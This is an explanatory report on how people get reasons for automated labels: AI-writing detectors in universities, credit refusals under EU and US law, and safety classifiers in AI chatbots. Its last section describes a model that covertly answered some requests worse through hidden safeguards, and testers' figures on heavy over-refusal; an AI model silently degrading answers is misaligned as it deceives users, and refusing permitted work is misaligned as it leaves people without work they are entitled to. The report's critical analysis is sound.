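The entrepreneur Markus Goldbach, who spent a decade building plagiarism-detection tools, writes in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* (2026) that when a student copied a paragraph, a dated source existed and the evidence held up in a hearing. With AI writing, "There is no source to match." Colorado State University's *Why you can’t find Turnitin’s AI Writing Detection tool* likewise objects that users can't click through to a side-by-side comparison, as they can in a plagiarism report. The University of Westminster says plagiarism software is losing value because AI produces original text.

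A teacher who has the essay and its source side by side can check the match herself, just as she could check a proposed path through the maze in Fok and Weld's example.

Teachers can check some signs of AI writing themselves. Vanderbilt advised them to look for invented sources and factual errors, to compare an essay with the student's earlier work, and to talk to the student. A teacher can use a library catalogue to find out whether a cited book exists. If it doesn't, something is wrong with the essay, though this doesn't prove that a program wrote it. Many AI-written essays contain no such mistake, and when one does, a detector's percentage doesn't show where it is.

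### Explaining a detector with LIME, SHAP and Anchor

Researchers have tried to find reasons for detectors' labels using general methods for explaining classifiers. Schoenegger, Xia and Roth (2024) tested three of these methods in *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text*, including LIME, which removes words and fits a simple formula to the classifier's scores.

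SHAP also gives each word a number, but it averages the word's effect over different combinations of the other words. Suppose a detector gives a sentence a score of 0.1 without the words "crucial" and "tapestry", 0.4 with only "crucial", 0.3 with only "tapestry", and 0.9 with both. Adding "crucial" raises the score by 0.3 when "tapestry" is missing and by 0.6 when it is present, so "crucial" gets the average, 0.45. The same calculation gives "tapestry" 0.35. The two numbers add up to the full rise from 0.1 to 0.9.

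Anchor looks for a rule instead, for example that the detector will label a text as AI in 70% of cases if it contains the word "delve".

The researchers applied the methods to three detectors from 2019 to 2023, using short answers written by people or by ChatGPT. To test whether the explanations were faithful to the detector, they mixed sentences from human and AI texts and had a detector label the mixture. They then checked whether the word an explanation ranked highest came from the source the detector had named, human or AI. With SHAP it did in 69% of cases, compared with 57% for random rankings and 55% for LIME. LIME's explanations also varied between runs on the same text, with an agreement of only 0.14 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

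Thirty-six people with a background in computer science tried to predict the detectors' labels. They saw labelled texts and guessed the labels of new texts. They then saw explanations for the first set and guessed the labels of the new texts again.

| Method | Correct guesses before explanations | Correct guesses after | "I understand why the detector decided this" (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 74.1% | 64.4% | 3.60 |
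| Anchor | 69.4% | 69.9% | 2.57 |
| SHAP | 75.5% | 77.8% | 3.06 |

Only the fall with LIME was statistically significant, yet participants rated LIME the most useful. Schoenegger and colleagues suspect this is partly because LIME shows just ten words, while SHAP gives a number for every word. They advise against showing such explanations to untrained users.

The participants predicted what the detector would do and did not judge whether it was right, so the study doesn't show how teachers would treat a wrong flag. It does suggest that highlighted words help even less here than in sorting reviews. Most readers can infer something about a reviewer's opinion from "terrible", but few know which words separate ChatGPT's answers from a person's.

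### TELL, a detector that writes comments

*Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) presents a detector designed to give reasons for its verdicts. The detector, TELL, is a language model that copies out a text, marks passages in it, comments on each one and then gives a verdict. Each comment includes a judgment of whether the passage points to a person or an AI, an explanation and a score.

In one example, a text on file sharing says that a system uses two servers, but then describes one of them as the client. TELL marks the contradiction as a sign of AI. A teacher who knows the subject can quickly confirm the contradiction, but it is harder to tell whether an AI wrote the text, because students contradict themselves too.

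Creo and Ranganath first taught the model the format with about 2,300 examples annotated by other language models. At this stage it could hardly detect AI writing. They then trained it with rewards for comments that pointed to the right author and that another language model, acting as judge, found credible. The model also learned to give each comment a score that matched the judge's opinion, so the score reflects how credible the comment is likely to seem, not how much the passage affected the verdict.

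TELL writes its comments before its verdict, so the comments can influence the verdict. But as with any reason written first, the verdict may also depend on something the comments leave out.

TELL has had no human evaluation, and Creo and Ranganath write that they couldn't afford one. Instead, five language models compared TELL's comments on 200 texts with those of human experts, judging qualities such as concreteness and plausibility. The models preferred TELL's in 72.3% of comparisons. TELL's comments were about a quarter longer on average, though, and Walter Laurito and others showed in 2025 that language models favour text written by language models.

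The result does not show whether a teacher with TELL would accuse fewer innocent students. Creo and Ranganath acknowledge that reasons can make people hold on to a wrong label. They tried to counter this by rewarding a mix of comments for and against AI authorship, which showed some promise with the examination answers.

Some texts may contain nothing that justifies labeling them human or AI. When Creo and Ranganath read texts that TELL had misclassified, they often couldn't identify any specific sign of a human or an AI author.

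### How accurate the detectors are

For a teacher, a detector with no reasons might still be worth having if it were almost always right. Creo and Ranganath compared 16 detectors on 5,000 texts, half of them AI-written. These are five of the results:

| Detector | AUROC | AI texts caught when 1% of human texts get a wrong flag |
|---|---|---|
| TELL | 0.927 | 63.8% |
| MAGE | 0.913 | 4.2% |
| Pangram-EditLens | 0.911 | 58.3% |
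| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.861 | 59.0% |
| Binoculars | 0.616 | 1.4% |

AUROC is the probability that the detector gives a random AI text a higher score than a random human text, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. TELL and MAGE have similar AUROCs but would perform very differently in use. If AI wrote 2,000 of 10,000 essays, each detector would wrongly flag 80 of the 8,000 human-written essays at a false positive rate of 1%. TELL would correctly flag about 1,276 essays, and roughly one in 17 of its flags would be wrong. MAGE would correctly flag 84, and about half of its flags would be wrong.

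If AI had written only 200 of the essays, more than four in ten of TELL's flags would be wrong as well. Detectors are therefore more useful when more students use AI, and many now do. Times Higher Education's *AI usage higher among American students, finds Turnitin* (2026) reports that half of the student work Turnitin's tools assessed showed at least some evidence of AI writing, although this figure comes from the detector itself.

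The comparison left out commercial products such as Turnitin's, whose code isn't public. Turnitin aims to wrongly flag fewer than 1% of documents written entirely by people, and before each update it tests its model on 700,000 academic papers from before ChatGPT. To keep wrong flags rare, the company accepts missing some AI text, so a document it scores at 50% AI-written could be as much as 65%. If those papers are representative of what today's students write, a student who writes her own essays has a small chance of being wrongly flagged on each one.

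Results from one set of texts often don't carry over to another. Fast-DetectGPT's developers reported an AUROC of 0.989, while three other teams measured 0.84, 0.55 and 0.46. DeJager (2026), in *84% of students use AI for homework*, cites an older test of 14 tools in which about 20% of AI texts passed as human. That share rose to about 52% when someone had edited the texts by hand and 71% when a program had paraphrased them. In another older test, detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61.3% of texts by non-native English writers.

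Dropping a detector does not end wrong accusations. *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software* (2026), a memo by William Davis, vice provost of Washington State University, mentions research in which human experts wrongly suspected at least 4% of human-written texts of being AI-generated, a higher rate than Turnitin claims for its detector. But an expert can explain her suspicion and answer questions about it.

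### Universities that stopped, and teachers who carry on

Baylor University in Texas let Turnitin's AI detector expire at the end of 2023, and its *Turnitin AI Expiration* gives uncertainty about the detector's accuracy as the main reason. Many more universities dropped the detector in 2025 and 2026, often for similar reasons. The University of Waterloo's *Discontinuing use of AI detection functionality in Turnitin* (2025) reports that the detector flagged more than one human-written text as 100% AI in the Canadian university's own tests. Waterloo dropped it in September 2025, also citing bias and cost.

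The University of Cape Town stopped using AI detectors in October 2025. *UCT discontinues AI detection tools, including Turnitin's AI Score* (Nozulela, 2025) reports that the university prefers to teach the ethical use of AI and redesign its courses instead of relying on automated surveillance. The University of the Free State followed in July 2026, amid concern about reliability, fairness and due process, according to Nova News' *UFS to stop AI detection software across all faculties*. For *SA universities move beyond AI detection tools*, Mashabane (2026) asked nine South African universities about their practice. Some had stopped using detectors, one had never used them, and many said that a detector's result can't be conclusive evidence of misconduct.

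Washington State cancelled its contract in February 2026. Davis estimates that a 1% false positive rate would have produced almost 1,485 wrong flags among the 148,547 pieces of work that Turnitin analysed in autumn 2024. His estimate, like Vanderbilt's figure of 750, assumes that people wrote all of the work. He adds that Berkeley, Indiana, Michigan State and other large universities have banned the tool in misconduct cases.

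Other universities have left Turnitin, or are reconsidering it, over data or money. Arcadia University let its contract lapse in June 2026 because new terms gave Turnitin a permanent licence to use students' papers to develop products, including AI. Times Higher Education's *Southampton dumps Turnitin over use of students’ work to train AI* (2026) reports that the University of Southampton won't renew its contract beyond 2026–27 for a similar reason, and that Turnitin denies the accusations. The magazine's *UCL rethinks Turnitin use amid AI training concerns* (2026) reports that University College London is also reconsidering its use of the company. Capilano University's *Turnitin access ends April 30th* (2026) lists budget cuts, privacy, equity and doubts about how well the tool works as reasons.

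Universities that stop using AI-writing detectors seldom cite the lack of reasons for flags, though Vanderbilt and Colorado State are the clearest examples of those that did. The lack of reasons may still have influenced some of the other decisions. A university that can't check individual flags has only the average error rate to go by, so it can't rebut a student who says her flag is an error. Washington State also objected that students don't see the result before the teacher does, so they can't raise a problem in advance.

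The withdrawals met resistance. WSU Faculty Senate's *Turnitin AI Detection Cancellation and Faculty Support for Identifying Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) records complaints that the software disappeared mid-semester and that not every course can replace written assignments with in-class work. Some universities keep the detector and add instructions for using it. For instance, the University of Wisconsin-Superior's *How to Use and Interpret Turnitin AI Writing Detection* warns staff that short or repetitive documents can produce invalid results.

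Detectors remain common in American schools. DeJager cites a 2025 survey in which 43% of public-school teachers of grades 6 to 12 said they used one regularly, and another 27% had tried one. In an earlier survey by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, 39% reported regular use, according to K-12 Dive. The share who had ever used one has hardly grown, from 68% in the organisation's survey for 2023–24 (Education Week, 2024) to 70% in 2025, although the questions may have differed.

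### When a student contests the percentage

Between 2023 and 2025, Washington State University's hearing boards found students "not responsible" in 33% of AI cases because the accuser had submitted a detector's result without other evidence. The boards could not establish what had happened from a percentage, so these findings don't show that the students were innocent. The university also doesn't allow a detector to be the only support for a case.

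LCW's *Court rules that university must expunge record for student* (2026) describes the case of Orion Newby, a first-year student at Adelphi University, near New York, in a programme for students with autism. Tutors from the programme had helped him with a history essay. Turnitin scored it as 100% AI-generated, and his professor gave him a zero. Newby went to court after Adelphi rejected his appeal. Newsday reports that Adelphi told the court that Turnitin was "reliable, accurate and an important tool" and that the professor had also considered the essay's content.

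On 28 January 2026 the judge ordered Adelphi University to clear Orion Newby's record. She called its decisions "without valid basis and devoid of reason" (Rutgers University, *Samuel Quoted in AI Lawsuit Against Student*, 2026). The type of proceeding Newby brought reviews whether an institution acted arbitrarily or broke its own rules, and LCW attributes the outcome to the lack of a fair process. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* instead describes the ruling as a finding that he had not used AI.

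In Britain, the student ombudsman has upheld complaints on similar grounds. Times Higher Education's *Students win plagiarism appeals over generative AI detection tool* describes a university that had not properly considered a student's evidence, including notes from planning the essay. When the university reconsidered the case, it found no misconduct. The detector provided no reasons for the student to rebut, but the student could show how the essay was written.

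Other students try to avoid being flagged. NPR's *Teachers Are Using Software To See If Students Used AI* (2025) describes a Maryland school student named Ostovitz, whose teacher suspected her of using AI and later dropped the suspicion. She now runs all her homework through several detectors before she hands it in. Creo and Ranganath cite reports of students who add typing errors, simplify their style or put their own writing through "humanizers", programs meant to make AI text look human. These students are guessing what the detectors respond to, much as the Reddit users guessed why a post had vanished. A student can't see Turnitin's result unless her teacher shares it, so by checking with another detector she learns only how that program would score her essay.

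## Credit refusals and the legal right to an explanation

A student wrongly flagged by a detector knows that she wrote her own essay, but someone refused credit may not know whether the label is wrong, because "not creditworthy" is a forecast about payments she hasn't had the chance to make. The applicant can only check whether the company had the right facts about her and how it used them, and she needs the company's help to do that. In the European Union, a dispute over a phone contract has settled much of what the company must tell her.

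### A phone contract for €10 a month

An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer, identified as CK in court papers, a contract costing €10 a month. It did so because she was rated not creditworthy enough in an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her "meaningful information about the logic involved". The phrase comes from Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and concerns decisions that a program makes without human involvement and that significantly affect a person. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that calculating a score can itself be such a decision if the lender relies heavily on the score.

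Dun & Bradstreet objected that its method was a trade secret, but a federal court ruled against the company in October 2019. The company had told CK nothing about its method except that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting".

The ruling became final, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce it, decided that the company had already told CK enough. She went to court again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked an expert what the company should disclose. He said it should disclose the personal data it had used, the formula, the value it had given her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. He also wanted a list of the scores that the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check the information.

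The Vienna court noticed that the company's information seemed untrue. The information gave CK a very good credit standing, yet the actual assessment had found her unable to afford €10 a month. In Jacovi and Goldberg's terms, "equal weighting" was perhaps a plausible reason but not a faithful one, and CK could not test it.

### What the company has to explain

The Vienna court referred the matter to the EU's Court of Justice, which ruled on 27 February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, that CK can demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. The word "actually" makes a faithful explanation a legal requirement. If the real assessment differed from the one the company described to her, the company must explain how it arrived at the real one, even if its calculations are complex.

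The explanation must also be concise and easy to understand. The judges rule that neither a complex mathematical formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement. They reason that the right to an explanation is meant to help people use their GDPR right to contest an automated decision, and CK can't do this effectively unless she understands the reasons for it. Even a formula that describes the decision exactly may leave her unable to work out which of her data counted against her.

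Under the ruling, companies may disclose their formulas, but merely handing over a complex one isn't enough, so a short points table with the applicant's own values filled in might well be acceptable.

As an alternative, the judges suggest that the Vienna court could find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her data would have led to a different result, which is a counterfactual explanation. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, notes that the national court must still decide the dispute.

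CK can obtain the data under another part of Article 15, and she may need both the data and the explanation. If the company had stored an old address, she could find the mistake in the data, but she would need the explanation to know whether the address had affected her score.

### Who gets to see a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to information if it would reveal a company's trade secret. The Court of Justice ruled that the GDPR doesn't permit such a general exclusion. A company that considers information secret, or that would have to reveal other people's data, must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in the individual case and decides how much the applicant may see. The judges cited the GDPR's statement that weighing these interests should not result in a refusal to provide any information at all.

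This arrangement could also help keep explanations faithful to the calculation, because an authority that has the formula and other people's scores can check whether the two match. CK could not do this with her own data alone. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must be able to verify the explanation herself, and the judges' answer does not include that requirement.

### Finding the smallest change

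In *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (2017), Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell proposed counterfactual explanations for automated decisions under the GDPR. To produce one, a program searches for the smallest change to the applicant's data that would have led to a different decision.

Let x be the applicant's data, f the model that calculates her score, and y′ the score she needs. The program looks for altered data x′ that make the following sum as small as possible:

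λ · (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′).

The first term is large if the altered data still miss the required score, and the second is large if they differ a lot from the real data. The number λ determines how much a miss counts, and the program raises it until x′ comes close enough to y′. The distance is

d(x, x′) = Σₖ |xₖ − x′ₖ| / MADₖ,

where k runs through the factors, such as income and age. MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, measures how much people typically differ on factor k. Without it, one euro of income would count as much as one year of age.

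Suppose a lender awards 2 points for every €1,000 of yearly income, deducts 3 for every €1,000 of debt, and adds 4 for every year at the current address and 1 for every year of age. It grants loans from 76 points. An applicant earns €30,000, owes €10,000, has lived at her address for two years and is 26. Her score is 60 − 30 + 8 + 26 = 64, so the lender refuses her. Each of these changes would have been enough by itself:

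| Factor | Her value | Value needed | MAD | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | €30,000 | €36,000 | €10,000 | 0.60 |
| Debt | €10,000 | €6,000 | €5,000 | 0.80 |
| Years at address | 2 | 5 | 4 | 0.75 |
| Age | 26 | 38 | 10 | 1.20 |

The smallest change is to her income, so the lender would write, "If your income had been €36,000, we would have granted the loan." With λ set to 1, the sum is 144 for her real data, 36.3 for an income of €33,000 and 0.6 for €36,000. The sum is lowest at about €35,988, where she would still miss the threshold by 0.025 points, so the program would have to raise λ or round up to avoid giving her a figure that leads to another refusal.

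Here the answer can be worked out by hand. With a neural network, the program changes x′ in small steps and keeps those that reduce the sum. This works even if nobody understands the network, and anyone with access to it can check the result by entering the altered application. A counterfactual explanation is therefore faithful in a limited sense, since it correctly states what the model would have done in one other case but doesn't describe the calculation.

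Giving an applicant only one of the changes in the table also reveals little about the lender's method. An applicant who saw all four could work out how the lender weighs the factors. Closing the same gap takes six units of income, four of debt, three years at an address or twelve years of age, so the weights must be in the ratio 2 : 3 : 4 : 1.

### Which change to report

She could gain the 12 points in many other ways. For example, an income of €33,000 with debts of €8,000 has a distance of 0.70, so it counts as a smaller change than paying off €4,000 of debt. Which change counts as smallest also depends on how the lender measures distance. If the MAD for debt were €8,000, paying off €4,000 would have a distance of only 0.50, and the lender would tell her about her debts instead of her income. Both explanations are true of the model. A lender that doesn't want to reveal that addresses affect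 the score can choose a counterfactual that leaves them out.

Telling a refused applicant that she would have received credit if she had been 38 is useless as advice, and a program can keep age fixed so that it never appears in an explanation. But if she suspects discrimination, she needs to know this, because it shows that the lender would have accepted an older person with the same finances. Leaving out facts that she can't change makes the advice more useful but weakens her grounds for a complaint.

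Even a change she can make may not help. Suppose she follows the explanation and takes a job at €36,000 in another city. She has lived at her new address for zero years, so her score is 72 − 30 + 0 + 26 = 68, and the lender refuses her again. The explanation was correct only if everything else stayed the same. It also described a past decision and did not commit the lender to a future one, so the lender may have raised its threshold or replaced its model by the time she reapplies.

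A counterfactual explanation can expose a factual error only if it mentions the incorrect fact. If the applicant had already paid off €4,000 and the lender's records were out of date, the sentence "If your debts had been €6,000" would alert her to the error at once. The sentence about income would lead her to look for a better-paid job. She could not judge from either sentence whether the rule itself makes sense, for example whether a year at the same address should count as much as €2,000 of income.

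### What people do with such reasons

Researchers have mostly studied people who imagine a refusal or judge a proposed change, not applicants whom a lender has turned down. In *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'* (2018), Reuben Binns and colleagues ran three experiments on how just people find automated decisions, including loan decisions. They compared four styles of explanation, one of which told people what change would have led to a different result. The style affected people's judgments mainly when the same person saw several styles. When people saw only one, as a refused applicant normally would, the situation mattered more than the style.

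In *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), Tomu Tominaga and colleagues tested the formula's assumption that people prefer the smallest change. Among 362 participants, acceptance of a suggested change did not depend on its distance from their current situation. Participants were most willing to act on the very smallest changes, but distance made no difference beyond these. A lender that reports the nearest counterfactual may therefore give the applicant the mathematically best answer, but one no more welcome to her than several others.

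Applicants could instead choose which changes to make. *GAM Coach* (2023), by Zijie Wang and colleagues, presents an interactive tool in which people say which of their circumstances they could change and how hard this would be. The 41 participants preferred plans based on their answers over generic ones. The Canada Tariff Finder lets importers experiment in a similar way.

These experiments measured perceived justice, acceptance and preference. They don't show whether people were better at recognising a mistaken refusal, and Wang and Yin's results for counterfactual explanations give little reason to think they were. A real applicant has more at stake and knows her own finances, so she may do better than the participants did. But contesting a refusal takes more than understanding it. CK won a court ruling in 2019 and was still fighting to have it enforced more than five years later.

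### Reasons for refusals in the United States

An American who is refused credit can get an explanation without invoking data protection law. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, the lender must give her specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It must send this adverse-action notice whether a person or a program made the decision. In *Reg B adverse action*, a user of a bankers' forum quotes the regulation, under which the lender must state its principal reasons and can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score or didn't meet internal standards.

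The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, says in its official interpretation, *Interp 9*, that the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This is again a requirement of faithfulness. The lender doesn't have to give a fixed number of reasons, but the agency thinks more than four are unlikely to help. The lender also doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For instance, it may write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's was too short.

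Under the interpretation, lenders may use several methods to select the reasons. In one, the lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants who only just qualified. If those applicants averaged 68 points for income, −24 for debt, 12 for address and 21 for age, the applicant in the example is 8 points behind on income, 6 on debt and 4 on address, and 5 ahead on age. Her notice could list "income, level of debt, length of residence".

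This list gives her three factors instead of one, and if she has no debts she will see that something is wrong. But she can't tell whether she missed the threshold by €1,000 of income or €20,000, as she could from the counterfactual explanation. If the records list debts of €10,000 when she owes €6,000, she won't discover the mistake from the words "level of debt".

The interpretation also requires lenders to name a factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant may not see how it relates to creditworthiness. Like "Chicago" in the hotel reviews, such a reason can be faithful and still baffle the reader.

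### Which federal guidance still stands

The CFPB published two circulars on how these duties apply to complex models. In the first, from May 2022, it said that a lender can't justify breaking the rules by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand (ABA Banking Journal, 2022). In the second, it concluded that lenders using AI may not tick reasons on the agency's sample form if those reasons don't accurately describe why they refused the applicant (CFPB, 2023).

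Neither circular is in force. CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on 12 May 2025, along with dozens of other documents. According to PYMNTS's *CFPB Halts Enforcement of 67 Guidance Documents Pending Review*, the agency's head, Russell Vought, wrote that the withdrawal is "not necessarily final" but that the agency should not rely on the documents during its review.

Liput (2026), in *CFPB Issues AI Underwriting Guidance On Adverse Action Notices*, writes that the agency issued a new Circular 2026-03 on 5 May 2026. His description of it so closely matches the withdrawn circular of May 2022 that he may have confused the two, so a lender should not rely on the new circular's number without seeing the document.

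Regulation B itself requires accurate, specific reasons, with no exception for complex models, so the duty doesn't depend on any circular. The CFPB amended the regulation with effect from 21 July 2026, but the three changes that the law firm Cooley lists in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* don't concern notices. One of them may still make notices less useful, because the regulation no longer recognises the "effects test", under which a lender could be liable for a neutral-looking rule that put a protected group at a disadvantage. An applicant who learns from her notice that her address counted against her, and suspects that this disadvantages people of her ethnic group, now has less basis for a complaint.

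PYMNTS's *Fed’s AI Warning Puts Banks’ Credit Denials Under Scrutiny* (2026) reports the Federal Reserve's warning that rent and employment records can serve as proxies for unfair lending. The article adds that the rights of an applicant refused because of her rental history depend on how the lender obtained the record.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act contains a second European right to an explanation. The European Commission's *Article 86* lets a person ask for clear and meaningful explanations of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision is based on the output of a system listed as high-risk in Annex III of the Act and has legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. High-risk uses include assessing loan applications (Euronews,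 *European Commission delays full implementation of AI Act to 2027*, 2025).

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation. The GDPR already provides one for decisions that a program makes alone, so Article 86 should matter most where an employee decides on the basis of a program's score. The person must request the explanation from the organisation that used the system, such as the phone operator, whereas CK had to pursue the company that calculated her score. The article requires an explanation of the "main elements" of the decision and doesn't mention counterfactual explanations.

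Refused applicants probably can't use the right to an explanation in Article 86 before 2 December 2027. EU legislators amended the Act in the summer of 2026. According to the amended timetable in Holistic AI's *Article 113*, the Act has applied in general since 2 August 2026, and Article 86 is not among the exceptions. But the right depends on a system being classified as high-risk, and the rules that classify the systems in Annex III don't apply until December 2027. The amending regulation on EUR-Lex attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities not being ready in time.

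Some scoring programs may stay outside the Act even after 2027. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that the Act covers high-risk systems that were on the market before 2 August 2026 only if someone significantly modifies them, and that systems used by public authorities have a separate deadline. If that exemption extends to Article 86, a lender could keep using an old, unmodified program to refuse people credit without owing them this explanation.

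For now, refused applicants in the EU have to rely on the GDPR, which may also change. In November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments that would have weakened Article 22, the GDPR's main safeguard against purely automated decisions. The proposal was still before the Council and the European Parliament in July 2026, according to *The Digital Omnibus is going on summer break. Your rights are not* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups. EDRi also reports that a draft compromise between the member states had dropped the change to Article 22.

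## Blocked requests and age predictions in AI chatbots

A borrower who is refused a loan knows they were refused, but an AI chatbot user may not know that a classifier has labelled them, because they may still get a fluent answer from a weaker model or under stricter settings.

Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies run automated classifiers alongside the language model that writes the answers. Some classifiers label single requests, for example as "cybersecurity" or "biology". Others label whole accounts, for example as probably belonging to someone under 18. Depending on the label, the system may pass a request to another model, return nothing, or filter certain topics out of all the user's conversations. The companies describe the categories on help pages, which users have little reason to read until something goes wrong.

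### A hidden label in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. It gave a few vetted partners the same underlying model, without some of the safeguards, under the name Claude Mythos 5. Fable's new classifiers screened for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and frontier AI development, meaning work on the most advanced AI models. They also screened for distillation, the attempt to copy a model's abilities by training another model on its output.

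When a classifier detected a request involving cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user received a notice. For frontier AI development, Fable itself would still answer, but less well. These safeguards "will not be visible to the user", according to the original system card, the document in which Anthropic describes the model's tests and safeguards (quoted in Willison, 2026). The card listed three possible methods: changing the text that the model receives, adding numbers to its internal calculations to push them in a chosen direction (steering vectors), and training a small set of additional weights.

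Suppose an engineer asks Fable how to spread the training of a large model over thousands of chips, and gets a well-written but mediocre plan. She can't tell whether a classifier intervened or the model isn't good at this. If she doesn't know about the safeguard, she won't think to ask. She may build on the plan, and she can't report an error because she has no way to notice one.

Anthropic estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations. But far more people had reason to worry, because anyone who used Fable for work on AI could now suspect that the safeguard had caused a disappointing answer.

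### The backlash and the apology

Criticism began within hours. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that open-source researchers objected, as did AI safety experts who usually side with the company. Nathan Lambert, who develops open models, called it "appalling" to lose access to leading models in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, wrote that the policy strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype used to justify monopolies.

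Some critics objected to the restriction itself, not only its secrecy. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, argued that a company worried about AI speeding up its own development should stop using its best model for that purpose and let everyone else use it, the reverse of what Anthropic was doing. A visible notice doesn't answer this objection. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz accepts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic had legitimate reasons for the restriction but calls the way it handled these requests a serious mistake.

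Anthropic apologised the next day and said it had made "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests about frontier AI development would now go visibly to Opus 4.8, like the others, and developers using Claude through its programming interface (API) would get a reason for each refusal. The company kept the restriction. Its terms already prohibit using Claude to build competing models, and a spokesperson quoted in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) also cited national security, including the risk that Claude might help adversaries optimise their chips.

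A US export-control directive stopped all access to Fable 5 on 12 June, according to Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*. This was a separate matter, and Anthropic later restored the model.

### Why Anthropic chose to hide it

Willison (2026), in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, reproduces Anthropic's explanation that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. Anthropic said a hidden safeguard can target requests more narrowly, which let the company release the model quickly "with very few false positives".

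The argument has some merit. Anyone whose request is visibly blocked learns which side of the classifier's boundary it fell on. A company that expects people to probe the boundary will therefore set it to catch many requests beyond those it wants to stop, including some from honest users. By this reasoning, the engineer learns that a classifier flagged her, but more people like her get flagged. Anthropic's spokesperson did warn that users might see more false positives while the company refined the classifiers.

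The claim of "very few false positives" is hard to test, however. On its help pages, Anthropic asks users to report wrongly blocked requests, and it uses these reports to make the classifiers more precise. Users could not have reported errors made by a hidden safeguard, so any that Anthropic's own tests missed would probably have gone uncorrected.

### How often the classifiers trigger

The 0.03% figure is a trigger rate, the share of requests that a classifier flags, and it does not measure how many of those flags are wrong. At that rate, a classifier flags 300 of every million requests. If 270 of those concern frontier AI development, one flag in ten is wrong, and if only 30 do, nine in ten are wrong.

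*Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* collects several trigger rates measured by outside testers. The testing company Artificial Analysis found that Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable in about 8% of its tasks. Fable refused about 35% of the long tasks in the Agents' Last Exam test. It also refused almost all the biology and cybersecurity questions in tests by another company, Vals AI.

Vals AI also scored Fable twice on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable got 93.18% when the answers from Opus 4.8 counted and 55.56% when every refusal counted as a failure, so the classifiers must have flagged at least 37.6% of the questions. Most of the flags probably prevented no harm, because these are exam questions, but the flag rate alone doesn't show that.

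It also depends on what counts as an error. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company launched Fable with almost all biology requests blocked so that it could release the model for other uses sooner. Suppose a student asked how manufacturers make a live vaccine, and Opus answered with a notice that the question concerned biology. The label would be correct under the rule, but the rule was meant to keep malicious users from getting help with weapons. By that standard the label would be a false positive, and Anthropic counts it as one. The word "biology" lets the student check the label against the rule but doesn't tell her whether the company considers her question dangerous.

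Anthropic announced an improved classifier on 7 August. It had rewritten the classifier's rules with advice from experts, described harmless uses in detail, produced new training examples from the rules and retrained the classifier on them. Raising the score at which the old classifier blocked a request would have been simpler, but it would also have let through more dangerous requests. In Anthropic's tests, the new classifier cut the number of biology requests that went to the weaker model by about 85%. Many of the requests no longer sent there were presumably harmless, and Anthropic says that the new classifier still generally catches dangerous and ambiguous research. The figure doesn't show how many of the remaining requests are sent there by mistake.

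### What users of Claude see now

The rules in Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* apply to Fable 5 and its successors, 5.1 and 5.2:

| Category | What happens to a flagged request |
|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware | Opus 4.8 answers |
| Much biology with both harmless and harmful uses, such as toxicology | Opus 5 answers |
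| A narrow set of tasks in frontier AI development | Opus 5 answers |
| Attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning | The system blocks the request |

In Anthropic's apps, the user sees a notice that the model has changed, and the answer shows the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays with the Opus model until she switches back. She can also change a setting so that a flagged request pauses the conversation instead of switching models.

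The classifiers examine all of the model's input, including attached files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A user who asks the chatbot to shorten her gardening club's newsletter might therefore get a notice because the attached file contains an article on poisonous plants. The label will seem absurd to her if she looks only at her own request.

A wrong label can also cost the user money. If the system blocks a request before the model has written anything, Anthropic charges for it when the category is biology, distillation or frontier AI development, but not when it is cybersecurity. The company says it does this because charging hinders coordinated attacks on the safeguards and because its false positive rates are lowest in the three charged categories, but it doesn't state the rates. If the system interrupts an answer, the user pays for the part already written.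 When an Opus model takes over, its answer costs extra, although Anthropic gives a credit for part of the cost of the switch.

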